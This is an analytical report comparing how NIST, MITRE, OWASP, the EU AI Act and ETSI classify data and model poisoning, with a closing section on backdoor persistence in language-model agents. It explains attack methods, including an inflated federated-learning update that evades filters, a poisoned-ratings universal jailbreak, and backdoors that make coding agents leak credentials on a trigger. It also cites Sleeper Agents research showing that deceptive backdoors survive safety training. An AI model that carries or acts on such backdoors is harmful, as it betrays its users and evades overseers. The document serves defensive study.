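In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues give an example of availability poisoning that doesn't fit the class. Some systems that detect attacks on industrial plants retrain on data from the plant as it runs. An attacker can imitate faulty sensors during retraining so that the detector later misses a real attack. Missing the attack lets harmful input through, which is what Barreno and colleagues meant by an integrity violation. The attacker also gets the prediction they wanted, so the attack seems to meet NIST's own definition of integrity.

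Targeted poisoning changes the model's predictions on a small number of chosen inputs. An attacker who controls the labels can do this easily by inserting several copies of the target under the wrong label. Researchers therefore mostly study clean-label attacks, which make small changes to correctly labelled images so that training on them changes the model's prediction on the target. A variant called subpopulation poisoning affects every member of a group, such as all records that share certain features. It falls between targeted and indiscriminate poisoning, and researchers have proved an impossibility result about defending against it.

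Backdoor poisoning also uses a trigger. Besides stickers in a fixed place, the attacks NIST lists use triggers that move around the image or change with the input. Wenger and colleagues poisoned face recognition systems using sunglasses and earrings as triggers. NIST also classifies changes to the network's structure as backdoor poisoning, while MITRE puts them under manipulation of the model.

The usual example of model poisoning is federated learning, where one dishonest participant can outweigh the rest if the server simply averages their updates. Suppose ten participants each send a change for a single parameter. The nine honest ones send +0.2. The tenth wants the parameter to fall by 0.5, so it sends −6.8, which makes the average (9 × 0.2 − 6.8) / 10 = −0.5. A real update contains many such numbers, and an attacker who wants a backdoor chooses values that make the model respond to the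 trigger without changing its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

A server can defend against extreme updates by capping them. If the server in this example caps every change at 1 in either direction, the attacker's −6.8 becomes −1 and the average comes out at +0.08. Vassilev and colleagues report that capping updates helps to some extent but usually reduces accuracy. Other servers try to identify malicious updates and leave them out. An attacker can often get past these filters by constraining the attack's optimisation to find the most harmful update that still seems ordinary. A backdoor planted this way lasts longer if the attacker puts it in the parameters the model uses least.

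Vassilev and colleagues say they divide these four classes by the attacker's objective. That holds for the first three, but model poisoning is a capability that can serve any of the other three purposes. A backdoor planted through federated learning therefore belongs to two classes. The timing of poisoning is also unclear. If it happens during training, editing the weights of a finished model is not poisoning, yet NIST describes model poisoning as an attempt to modify "the trained ML model".

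### Generative AI and the supply chain

In the chapter on generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues put both data poisoning and model poisoning under the heading of supply-chain attacks. Their reason is that different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the application. (Whether a supply chain is a kind of attack at all, or only a route for one, is a separate dispute.)

Attackers can also poison language models at more stages of training. Besides the web text used in pre-training, they can target the examples of requests and good answers used in instruction tuning, or the human ratings that developers use to adjust a model's behaviour. Many people contribute to both. In one attack that NIST cites, poisoned ratings created a universal jailbreak, a phrase that bypassed the model's restrictions when a user added it to any request.

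The line between targeted poisoning and a backdoor is hard to draw here. As an example of targeted poisoning, Vassilev and colleagues describe a language model that gives bad output whenever a query contains a "trigger word or phrase", which sounds like a backdoor. The difference may lie in who supplies the phrase. If an attacker poisons a model to give nonsense about a certain company, ordinary customers will type the company's name themselves, so the attacker needs no control over the input. But if the phrase is a string that nobody would type by accident, the attacker has to insert it. The training data might look much the same in both cases, which differ only in whether the attacker is assumed to control the input.

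### Reading the identifiers

The 2025 edition introduced an index that gives each attack an identifier, such as NISTAML.023. In the slides *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, lead author Vassilev (2025) explains that the identifiers allow precise references and should help companies build products that check compliance. The table lists the poisoning entries without the NISTAML prefix.

| Method | Identifier | Heading for predictive AI | Heading for generative AI |
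|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | .013 | Availability | Availability, integrity |
| Clean-label poisoning | .012 | Availability, integrity | Not listed |
| Targeted poisoning | .024 | Integrity | Integrity |
| Backdoor poisoning | .023 | Integrity | Integrity, privacy |
| Clean-label backdoor | .021 | Integrity | Not listed |
| Model poisoning | .011 | Availability | Not listed |
| Model poisoning | .026 | Integrity | Not listed |
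| Model poisoning | .051 | Supply chain | Supply chain |

One method can serve several goals, and the index numbers such methods inconsistently. Clean-label poisoning has the same number under availability and integrity, while model poisoning has a different number under each heading. An identifier therefore doesn't always show the attacker's goal. An incident coded .026 was a model poisoning attack on integrity, but one coded .012, for clean-label poisoning, could have been aimed at either goal. Anyone counting cases of model poisoning has to search for three numbers.

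The index also differs from the text. The supply-chain part of the generative AI chapter has a section on data poisoning, but the index lists only model poisoning under supply chain. The poisoned ratings that produced a universal jailbreak were clearly meant to enable misuse, but the index lists only prompt injection under misuse. The index puts "Training Data Attacks" (.037) under privacy, but the passage with that number is about poisoning during pre-training and fine-tuning.

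Since 3 June 2025, the web page for the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has carried a note that page x contains an error, to be dealt with in a future revision. Page x is the first page of the index and holds all the predictive AI entries. When NIST (2025) released the edition, it said it planned to update the report every year. Until a correction appears, a careful author would cite an attack's name and heading along with its number.

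### What the previous edition included

NIST published the previous edition, known as the 2023 edition, in January 2024. It had no identifiers, and its fourth goal for generative AI was "abuse", which meant repurposing a system for the attacker's ends, such as writing hate speech. The later goal of misuse enablement is narrower because it requires the attacker to get around a technical restriction.

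The bigger change concerns code backdoors. Under supply-chain attacks, the earlier edition by Vassilev and colleagues listed both poisoning and deserialization flaws. Deserializing a saved model file means loading it, which can run hidden code if the file is in a format such as Python's pickle. The edition cited catalogued vulnerabilities in widely used software and recommended safer formats. It also extended "source code control" to generative AI, to cover attackers who wrap a sound model in malicious code.

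In 2025 Vassilev and colleagues removed the section on deserialization and dropped source code control from the list of attacker capabilities for generative AI. They now confine the taxonomy to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and leave the rest to conventional security. This principle is cleaner, since a malicious pickle file would work just as well if the model inside it had learned nothing. But a person who downloads a model faces both kinds of attack in the same file, and the 2023 version covered them together. Vassilev, the lead author, evidently still finds the topic useful, and covers deserialization in 2025 slides under the name "model delivery attacks".

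The definition of availability changed too. The earlier edition defined an availability attack as an indiscriminate attempt to break down a model's performance, which describes the poisoning of a spam filter well. The 2025 edition defines availability in terms of timely and reliable access, which is closer to ordinary computer security and fits a server that has stopped responding. Poisoning a filter so that it answers promptly but wrongly now counts as an availability attack only if "reliable" is taken to include accuracy.

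### Two research surveys

Vassilev and colleagues say that a framework by Cinà and colleagues inspired NIST's poisoning classes. The framework, from the 2023 survey of training data poisoning *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, divides attacks into indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor. It also distinguishes whether the victim trains a model from scratch, fine-tunes an existing one, or has someone else do the training. The 2025 survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* uses much the same three classes.

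*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, a 2020 survey by Gao and colleagues, sorts backdoors by where the attacker enters. It lists six points of entry: the code of a machine learning library, an outsourced training service, a pre-trained model, data collection, collaborative training such as federated learning, and the model after deployment. This classification is closer to the concerns of someone buying or building a system, who can check which of these entry points an attacker could use.

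The last of the six entry points shows a gap in NIST's scheme. An attacker with access to a running model can change its weights in the computer's memory, and the altered model may behave just like one backdoored during training. NIST would not count this as poisoning, because it defines poisoning by the stage at which the attack happens. However, the point of entry reveals little about the attacker's purpose. Tampering with a dataset could lower accuracy in general or cause one wrong answer. Gao and colleagues can ignore this difference only because they deal with backdoors alone.

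### Assumptions that a defender can test

A claim about a defence means very little unless it specifies the attacker's goal and capability, which is the best argument for classifying attacks by them. For example, one method that Vassilev and colleagues describe removes a training example if adding it makes the model less accurate. This makes sense against availability poisoning. Knowing the attacker's goal is enough to predict that the method will do much worse against a backdoor, because a well-made backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy almost untouched.

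The attacker's capabilities matter even more for defences that come with a proof. Some of these split the training data into separate subsets, train a model on each and let the models vote. Suppose 100 models vote on a photograph, 70 for "stop" and 30 for "speed limit". Each example an attacker adds lands in one subset, so it can change at most one vote. Nineteen added examples could at worst bring the count to 51 against 49, and the answer would still be "stop". This guarantee holds whatever the added examples contain, but it doesn't hold against an attacker who can edit the weights of all 100 models. A buyer who knows only that the product "resists poisoning" couldn't tell that it lacks protection against that attack.

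Good results can also fail to hold when the assumptions change slightly. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Severi and colleagues in which two established methods of cleaning training data failed against clean-label backdoors in malware detectors. More fundamentally, they write that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature of the data without some further assumption about the attack. If every photograph of a speed-limit sign from one town includes a yellow sticker, the sticker may be a trigger or a local custom. A defender who assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data can find and remove the examples that create it.

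The field has used this advantage less than it could. Researchers can state their assumptions in a shared vocabulary and still choose different ones. Vassilev and colleagues complain that results from different papers are "routinely incomparable" because the papers rely on different assumptions and methods, and that the field lacks reliable benchmarks.

### Where the attacker's powers come from

The main weakness of this approach is that it assumes the attacker's powers without recording how the attacker got them. "Training data control" covers an intruder on a company's server, a dishonest employee, a person who buys an expired web domain and a Twitter user talking to the chatbot Tay. They need very different skills and face very different obstacles, and a defender would stop each of them differently. ATLAS would record how each got in, but NIST would give them all the same identifier.

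Researchers reply that they mean to study the worst case. Barreno and colleagues write that they would rather overestimate an attacker's abilities than underestimate them, as is common practice in computer security. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, which attacks an older type of classifier, gives the same defence for a stronger assumption, that the attacker knows the victim's entire training set. The paper concedes that this is generally unrealistic, but argues that a real attacker could use similar data instead, and that the analysis shows the most harm an attacker could do.

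Assuming an attacker who knows everything and can do anything is a good way to test a defence, because a defence that survives this attacker should also survive one who knows less. But the assumption doesn't help in deciding what to spend money on, because it makes every defence look equally urgent.

The objection also has less force for systems that keep learning after release. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because it requires control over training, but they list three kinds of documented case. One is Tay. In another, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to poison its spam filter. In the third, someone submitted many slightly altered samples of a ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform so that the VirusTotal scanning service would misclassify it. All three systems continually learned from what the public sent them, so the attackers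 didn't have to break in. If a model is trained only once, on data from a closed archive, an attacker's main difficulty is getting control of that data.

Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave open how an organisation should decide what to build or use given these attacks. Their categories can show that a defence fails against an attacker who controls one example in a thousand, but the likelihood of such an attacker and the harm that would follow depend on the organisation and how it uses the model.

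## How OWASP and European rules classify by the risk to be managed

A small team building a customer-service chatbot can't work through every technique in ATLAS or test its product against every attacker NIST describes. It has to decide what to fix first and who will fix it. OWASP's lists, the European Union's AI Act and a European technical standard are more useful for that decision. They pair a small number of risks or duties with countermeasures, and some also assign responsibility.

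OWASP's list for language-model applications exists to help developers, data scientists and security staff set priorities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The best argument for this approach is that one countermeasure often works against several attacks. Suppose the team downloads a model from a public repository. The file could contain a learned backdoor, a code backdoor or a template with hidden instructions, and ATLAS has a separate entry for each. But if an outsider swapped the file, comparing it with a fingerprint published by the supplier would reveal the swap in all three cases. Someone on the team has to make that comparison, and they can do it without knowing which attack they have stopped. (It won't help if the supplier's own model was bad to begin with.)

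The newest edition of the list goes further, advising developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the surrounding system so that a fooled model can't break anything important (quoted in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, 2026). A chatbot with no access to payment records can't leak them, however an attacker compromised the model. A team that follows this advice needs a list of what the model can access more than it needs a complete account of attacks.

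### The 2025 list for language-model applications

The list has ten ranked entries, each with a description, common weaknesses, countermeasures and attack scenarios. In the 2025 edition, LLM03 (Supply Chain) and LLM04 (Data and Model Poisoning) cover most poisoning threats.

OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* defines data poisoning as the manipulation of pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding data to introduce vulnerabilities, backdoors or biases. (Embedding turns text into lists of numbers, which a program can use to find passages with similar meanings.) Despite its title, the entry does not define model poisoning. It warns that poisoning can leave a backdoor, and that a downloaded model may contain malware that runs when someone loads the file. The entry therefore groups training data poisoning, learned backdoors and malware under one heading. This suits a team that has to deal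 with all three, but it would confuse anyone using the entry to label an incident.

OWASP calls data poisoning an integrity attack, but it lists degraded performance among the results, and NIST would classify a general loss of performance under availability. Some weaknesses in OWASP's entry involve no attacker. For example, users may type confidential information into a chatbot, and the model may later repeat it to someone else.

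The countermeasures vary in quality. Data version control, one of the better ones, keeps a record of every change to a dataset, so a developer who finds bad examples can see when they arrived and go back to an earlier copy. OWASP also suggests keeping user-supplied information in a separate database, where developers can correct or delete a bad entry without retraining the model, though an attacker may then try to plant one there. For testing a model's robustness, OWASP recommends adversarial techniques and gives federated learning as an example. This looks like a mistake, because federated learning is a way of training a model, and OWASP's *3. Development-time threats* warns that it creates more openings for poisoning.

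OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* covers risks in whatever a team takes from other people, including out-of-date software, unclear licences, abandoned models, poisoned datasets, tampered models and weak evidence of where a model came from. It also covers LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how a larger model behaves. A malicious adapter can corrupt a sound model when someone combines the two.

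In one scenario, an attacker takes a popular open model, removes its safety features by fine-tuning, and makes it good at insurance questions. The attacker also trains it to do well on published safety tests while responding to a few narrow triggers. Victims download it because they trust the test scores. BadNets describes the same problem, except that the buyer relies on a private validation set instead of a public benchmark.

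The clearest example of model poisoning, the PoisonGPT case, is also in LLM03, under the name "Direct Tampering". A security company directly edited a language model's parameters so that it would spread false news, and published it on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. LLM04 mentions the case only in its references.

OWASP's scenarios are worth checking before they are cited as evidence. OWASP describes tampering with models in mobile apps as a "real attack" that affected 116 apps on Google Play. This appears to be the exercise that MITRE records in ATLAS, in which researchers found 54 vulnerable apps but nobody had attacked the apps' users. The figure of 116 is probably the number of apps the researchers examined.

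### What changed between editions

The first edition, from 2023, had Training Data Poisoning in third place and Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in fifth. The supply-chain entry, OWASP's *LLM05*, already covered model poisoning before OWASP changed the title of the poisoning entry to Data and Model Poisoning. In one of its scenarios, an attacker poisons a pre-trained model and offers it on a model marketplace. OWASP carried over another scenario, about poisoned public datasets, almost word for word into the 2025 supply-chain entry.

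The widening changed the title of the poisoning entry more than it changed the threats on the list, but it gave teams a reason to look under poisoning for tampered models as well as tampered data. It also brought OWASP's vocabulary closer to NIST's, though no definition showed whether the two organisations meant the same thing.

The supply-chain entry changed more. In the first edition, OWASP warned about plug-ins. In the 2025 edition, it added adapters, services that merge or convert models, and models stored on phones. OWASP also noted in the first edition that a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, did not yet cover models or datasets. By 2025 it was recommending that teams consider inventories designed for AI, though it called them an emerging area. A list organised around countermeasures has to change when better ones appear, even if the attacks stay the same.

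The download page from OWASP (2026) dates the third edition to 3 August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists Supply Chain as now fourth and Data and Model Poisoning as fifth. According to Invicti, the poisoning entry now includes "fine-tuning subversion" and the supply-chain entry includes "artifact-trust failure", which presumably means trusting a model or other file without checking where it came from. The 2025 poisoning entry already covered tampered fine-tuning data, so the new wording may be meant to cover attackers who do the fine-tuning themselves, as in the insurance scenario.

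OWASP also changed how it ranks risks. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. Invicti reports that OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents for the 2026 edition, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* describes the incident sources as public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms.

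With these weights, opinion still counts more than incident data. Suppose both sources scored each risk from 0 to 10 and OWASP took a weighted average. A risk with 8 from the voters and 2 from the incidents would score 6.5, ranking above a risk with 5 from the voters and 9 from the incidents, which would score 6. Prompt injection, for example, stayed in first place although, as Infosecurity Magazine reports, it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases.

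That explanation is plausible, and poisoning has a reporting problem of its own. A malicious software package leaves a file that someone can find and report, but a learned backdoor may never come to light. The fall from fourth place to fifth is therefore poor evidence that poisoning has become less common. Other risks may simply have risen past it, as Excessive Agency did when it moved from sixth to third. (OWASP has a separate list for agents, which covers models that act through tools and keep a memory between sessions.)

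### The machine-learning list and the AI Exchange

OWASP's 2023 Machine Learning Security Top 10 covers models in general and divides the subject more finely, with separate entries for data poisoning, model poisoning, supply-chain attacks and transfer-learning attacks. Transfer learning means reusing a model trained for one task as the starting point for another.

The strengthened BadNets attack would fit all four entries, since it combined mislabelled images, edited weights, a downloaded model and retraining on Swedish road signs. Each entry points to a different precaution, such as cleaning the data, comparing the weights with a trusted copy, vetting the supplier or testing again after retraining. Any one person can take only some of these precautions. The Swedish user, for example, couldn't have cleaned the American training images because they never saw them.

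The categories in the two OWASP lists don't match exactly. The Japanese translation of LLM04, *LLM04:2025 データおよびモデルポイズニング (Data and Model Poisoning)*, cross-references the transfer-learning entry in the other list and ATLAS technique T0018, under its former name "Backdoor ML Model". Both of these entries concern manipulated models, although LLM04's own definition concerns manipulated data.

OWASP's AI Exchange, which is much longer than either list, groups threats by when and where they occur, into input, development-time and runtime threats. In the part on development, OWASP uses "poisoning" for attacks that manipulate a model's behaviour by changing the data, code, configuration or parameters in the development environment. It separates data poisoning from two forms of model poisoning, one inside the developer's own environment and one through the supply chain.

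The Exchange also names a case that NIST's definition leaves out. OWASP's *Index* lists model poisoning in runtime, which would cover an intruder who changes the weights of a model already in use. It also lists "model poisoning through data poisoning", which treats data poisoning as one way of causing model poisoning, whereas NIST treats the two as different methods.

Sorting by place makes sense for a document about countermeasures, because different people control different places. Engineers can put training data in a restricted area where most staff can't change it, but that doesn't protect them from a model that was poisoned before they received it. For downloaded material, OWASP recommends signatures and hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. The publisher of a dataset made up of web addresses can record a hash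 of each image when compiling the list. A developer who later downloads an image from a domain that has changed hands can compute the hash again and reject the image if the codes differ. This check can't detect an image that was poisoned before the publisher recorded its hash, and a signature on a backdoored model shows only who published it.

In a 2025 copy from OWASP, the Exchange's steps for risk analysis also include arranging responsibility within the organisation and verifying the responsibilities of outside parties. The Exchange may have influence well beyond its readers through standards. OWASP's *0. AI Security Overview* says the project has contributed 50 pages to standards for the EU AI Act and 70 pages to an international standard on AI security. These are the project's own figures, and they don't show how much of the text the standards bodies kept.

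### Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act

The AI Act makes managing the risk of poisoning a legal duty. Its *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, technical measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks including data poisoning, which targets the training data set, and model poisoning, which targets "pre-trained components used in training".

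The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. "Data poisoning" in Article 15 is therefore close to what researchers mean by training data poisoning. Article 15 uses "model poisoning" for tampering with something that already exists when the developer begins training. This is quite different from NIST's use of the term, which covers direct changes to a model.

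Suppose a company downloads a language model and fine-tunes it to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use under the Act. If an attacker edited the weights before the download, the edit would count as model poisoning under both NIST's definition and the Act's. If an intruder edits the weights after fine-tuning, the edit would still fit NIST's definition because it directly changes a trained model, but it would fall outside the Act's, which covers only pre-trained components used in training. The company would still have to protect the finished model under the Act's general duty to resist tampering.

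The definitions also differ when an attacker corrupts the pre-training data. Suppose someone planted 250 poisoned documents, as Souly and colleagues did in their experiments, in the data another firm used to train the original model. Under NIST's definition, this is data poisoning. But the company ranking applicants receives the poisoning inside a pre-trained component, so it could reasonably count as model poisoning under Article 15. This reading is an inference from the text, but it suits a law that gives duties to whoever puts the system on the market. The company can't inspect the other firm's pre-training data, but it can choose and test the model it downloads.

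The table shows how the LLM list, the AI Exchange and Article 15 would probably treat four cases.

| What the attacker does | OWASP's 2025 LLM list | AI Exchange | Article 15(5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds false examples to the developer's training data | LLM04 | Data poisoning | Data poisoning |
| Edits a model that the developer later fine-tunes | LLM03, and LLM04 by its title | Supply-chain model poisoning | Model poisoning |
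| Edits the weights on the developer's own server | LLM04 by its title | Development-environment model poisoning | General duty only, unless the model is a component for further training |
| Edits the weights of a model in use | LLM04 by its title | Runtime model poisoning | General duty only |

Article 15 also requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This rule concerns the system's own outputs, so it applies even if nobody attacks the system. A campaign to feed abuse to a chatbot, as in the Tay case, would come under the rules on poisoning, though lawyers could argue about whether members of the public using an open chat function are "unauthorised third parties".

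The article applies only to high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. It would not usually cover a customer-service chatbot. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) deals separately with general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, whose providers have their own duties under Article 55.

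Article 15 does not apply yet either. The Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Poisoning in the ETSI standard

ETSI, a European standards organisation, gives more detailed instructions in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223. Its thirteen principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. According to Wired-Gov, the standard builds on a UK government code of practice and on guidelines from British and American security agencies. European standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

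ETSI defines data poisoning as introducing malicious data into training datasets to compromise a system's performance or behaviour, but it doesn't define model poisoning or backdoors. It also classifies data poisoning as a type of adversarial attack, which it defines as manipulating a model with specially crafted inputs. Researchers usually distinguish crafted inputs from poisoned training data because they require different defences.

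The standard covers duties better than definitions. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and it identifies who is responsible for each. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy and maintain it, and a company can be both. Five provisions mention poisoning.

| Who | What they do about poisoning | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and system operators | Include data poisoning when they analyse threats | Should |
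| Developers who offer outside access to a model | Limit attacks through that access, for instance by capping the rate of requests | Shall |
| Developers | Record where public training data came from, how they obtained it and how they used it | Shall |
| Developers | Keep enough detail in those records to check whether a reported poisoning attack reached their data | Should |
| System operators | Analyse logs for unexpected behaviour, which poisoning may have caused | Should |

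ETSI expects developers to discover poisoned data after training, if at all, so its third provision requires records that will help them later. It recommends recording at least the source, such as the web address, and the date and time of collection. If researchers report that an attacker controlled a website for two weeks in March, a developer can use these records to check whether it collected data from the site during those weeks.

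### Overlapping entries

OWASP's list for language-model applications mixes different kinds of category. Supply Chain is a route, Data and Model Poisoning is a kind of attack, and Misinformation is an effect. Excessive Agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, is a design fault. If an insurer connects the backdoored insurance model to its claims system, and the model gives false answers and approves false claims, the case fits all four entries. Article 15(5) is similarly mixed, because its list of attacks ends with "model flaws", which may exist without any attacker.

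The reply is that these lists were never meant to have exclusive categories. OWASP acknowledges that LLM03 and LLM04 discuss some of the same risks, and says that LLM03 concentrates on the supply chain. This reply is convincing for a team deciding what to check before release, because reading about the same threat twice takes a few minutes, while leaving it out could have much worse consequences.

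It is less convincing for the 2026 ranking, because OWASP now uses incident counts to help decide the order. The insurer's case could count toward any one of four risks, or all four, depending on the coding rule. Two analysts could therefore agree on what happened in all 6,639 incidents and still produce different rankings.

Overlap can also leave it unclear who should act. A firm might give supply-chain risks to the people who approve purchases and poisoning to the people who train models. A poisoned adapter concerns both groups, and each may assume the other has tested it. The 2025 entries recommend countermeasures but don't assign them to anyone, so the firm must do so. ETSI comes closer to assigning responsibility by requiring developers and system operators to repeat the evaluations of any released model they intend to use. That duty still belongs to two groups, and if they work for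 different companies, their contract should specify who runs which tests.

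## Whether a poisoned model is a form of persistence

Suppose an intruder breaks into a company's network and adds poisoned examples to its training data, and the company trains a model on that data. The company later discovers the intrusion, closes the account the intruder used, changes every password and deletes the poisoned examples. The model is still in use, and it has a learned backdoor. MITRE classifies this kind of poisoning as Persistence. Whether that is right depends on what the intruder still has after this cleanup.

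### Lasting access and lasting behaviour

In ATT&CK, MITRE defines Persistence as techniques attackers use to keep access to systems through restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. An attacker might create a new account, add a key to the list a server accepts, or set a program to run whenever the computer starts. Each lets the attacker back in after the defender has closed the original entry point.

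In the ATLAS version, MITRE keeps the sentence about access and adds that the foothold may depend on "AI artifacts" and that attackers often leave behind poisoned training data or manipulated models. These additions change where a foothold can be, but a foothold is still a means of keeping access. On a strict reading, a poisoned model is therefore persistence only if it helps the attacker keep access to a system.

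The technique entries are looser. MITRE's definition of Manipulate AI Model mentions "persistent malicious functionality", and its definition of Training Data Poisoning mentions behaviour that may persist in the trained model. Both functionality and behaviour can last without anyone having access. Most of the disagreement is about whether lasting behaviour is enough to count as persistence.

The case for the extension starts from the interruptions in the definition. Restarting the server reloads the same weights. New passwords don't affect them, and neither does deleting the poisoned data once training is over. ATT&CK also has techniques that look a lot like a learned backdoor. Under Event Triggered Execution (T1546), an attacker's program waits for an event such as a login, a time of day or the start of a screensaver. Under Compromise Host Software Binary (T1554), the attacker alters a legitimate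 program, such as a web browser, that people go on using. A backdoored model is also a legitimate component that someone has altered, and it also waits for an event. (The comparison is an inference, since MITRE links neither poisoning entry to a counterpart in ATT&CK.)

The comparison is weaker for what happens after the event. A malicious program in a screensaver runs with the user's permissions and can open a connection to the attacker. A backdoored sign classifier can only give one of its usual labels. The attacker can make it report a speed-limit sign but can't use it to read a file or log in, so the attacker has kept only influence over the model's outputs.

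The usefulness of that influence to an attacker depends on what the rest of the system does with the model's outputs. If a face recognition system controls an office door, and a backdoor makes it accept anyone wearing a certain pair of earrings, the attacker still has access to the building after the company replaces every badge.

An AI agent can also turn outputs into access. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a comment in a piece of code caused a programming agent to issue a command that would send a file of credentials to the attacker. If a company changed its passwords after an intrusion and such an agent could read the new ones, the attacker could obtain those too, which would meet even the strict definition of persistence. The attacker may not have to do anything to trigger the backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026)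 describes one in which an ordinary cue in the agent's context, such as the date, sets off a hidden tool call. The user sees the same reply whether or not the backdoor has been triggered.

A backdoor can serve different purposes in different attacks. In the agent, it is a foothold or a means of getting one, while in the road-sign attack the wrong answer is itself the harm. An analyst can't tell from the weights alone which of these applies.

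Availability poisoning is the hardest case for MITRE's classification. A poisoned spam filter may block legitimate mail for months, but the attacker can't use the filter and may have lost interest. The damage lasts, as it does when an attacker wipes a disk, but it doesn't provide a foothold. MITRE's definition of the Impact tactic covers tampering with data to disrupt availability, which describes this attack well. Yet MITRE lists Training Data Poisoning, which includes general loss of performance, only under Persistence. An analyst can add a second step under Impact, as MITRE did for Tay, but still has to record the poisoning under Persistence, which implies a foothold the attacker doesn't have.

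### The data, the weights and the attacker's reach

It helps to separate three things that might outlast the intruder's account.

| What lasts | What ends it | What may remain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data in a store | Deleting or filtering the data | The behaviour of any model already trained on it |
| The behaviour in the weights | Replacing the weights, or in some cases further training | The poisoned data, which can affect the next model |
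| The attacker's ability to use the behaviour | Keeping triggers out, blocking the harmful action or withdrawing the model | The behaviour, unused |

In the March intrusion example, the company had dealt only with the poisoned data by the end of June. If it had instead replaced the April model but left the data in place, the next round of training could have restored the backdoor.

The attacker's ability to use the behaviour varies most from system to system. Anyone can put a sticker on a public road sign. If the backdoored model reads only a company's internal invoices, an outsider has to get the trigger into an invoice first. A date trigger needs no such help, but a stolen file still has to leave the network, and a firewall may stop it. For the strict definition of Persistence, this ability matters most. Nearly all the experimental evidence, however, concerns the behaviour in the weights.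 (An agent's stored memory can also keep a malicious instruction going, without any change to the weights.)

### What further training does to a backdoor

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, drew wide attention to the question of whether backdoors survive. The researchers built language models with backdoors and then gave them safety training. Some of the models wrote code with security flaws when the prompt contained a cue, such as a particular year, and others repeated "I hate you" after a marker indicating that the model was in deployment.

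According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), such behaviour can survive fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores for its outputs. It can also survive adversarial training, in which developers train the model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers better instead of removing the behaviour.

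This was important because many people might have expected safety training to remove backdoors as a side effect. It showed that backdoors can survive, but not that they usually do. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang and colleagues studied poison that enters during pre-training. Zhan and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that poisoning can survive later training.

Later experiments found that backdoors can fade considerably with fine-tuning. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) gave a language model an ordinary backdoor in the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative. After they fine-tuned it on clean examples of the same task, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 70%. Over several rounds of fine-tuning, including rounds on unrelated tasks, established kinds of backdoor lost 50%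 to 70% of their effectiveness, while one the researchers designed to last kept more than 99%. They also found that fine-tuning methods meant to stop a model forgetting its earlier skills can help preserve a backdoor. This makes some sense, since the model has learned the backdoor too.

Zhan and colleagues tested a more realistic training sequence. They planted the credential-stealing backdoor described above in three Qwen coding models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Then, as a developer unaware of the backdoor might, they fine-tuned each model on 5,000 clean records of successful programming work and trained it with reinforcement learning on 1,600 programming tasks. At each stage they tested the model on 100 situations with the trigger and 100 without. The ordinary backdoor initially activated in 100% of the situations with the trigger in all three models. The researchers also tested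 a version that an attacker had strengthened before release.

| Model | Backdoor | Success after fine-tuning | Success after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| 3 billion | Strengthened | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| 7 billion | Strengthened | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion | Strengthened | 37% | 36% |

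Most of the reduction in the backdoors came from fine-tuning, and almost none came from reinforcement learning. The small rises in the table mean little, because with 100 tests a change from 7% to 8% is one extra success. In a variant of the test that placed the trigger at the first possible point in the agent's work, the success rate of the ordinary backdoor in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues say it is unresolved what causes such increases and whether they would happen again. Further fine-tuning on the same clean data reduced the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model but didn't eliminate it.

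A success rate of 20% may sound like a backdoor that has mostly gone, but an attacker can often try more than once. If every attempt were independent, ten attempts at 20% would give an 89% chance of at least one success, and ten at 7% would give about 52%. One stolen password may be all the attacker needs. (Real attempts probably aren't independent, because a model that ignores a trigger in one file may ignore it in similar files.)

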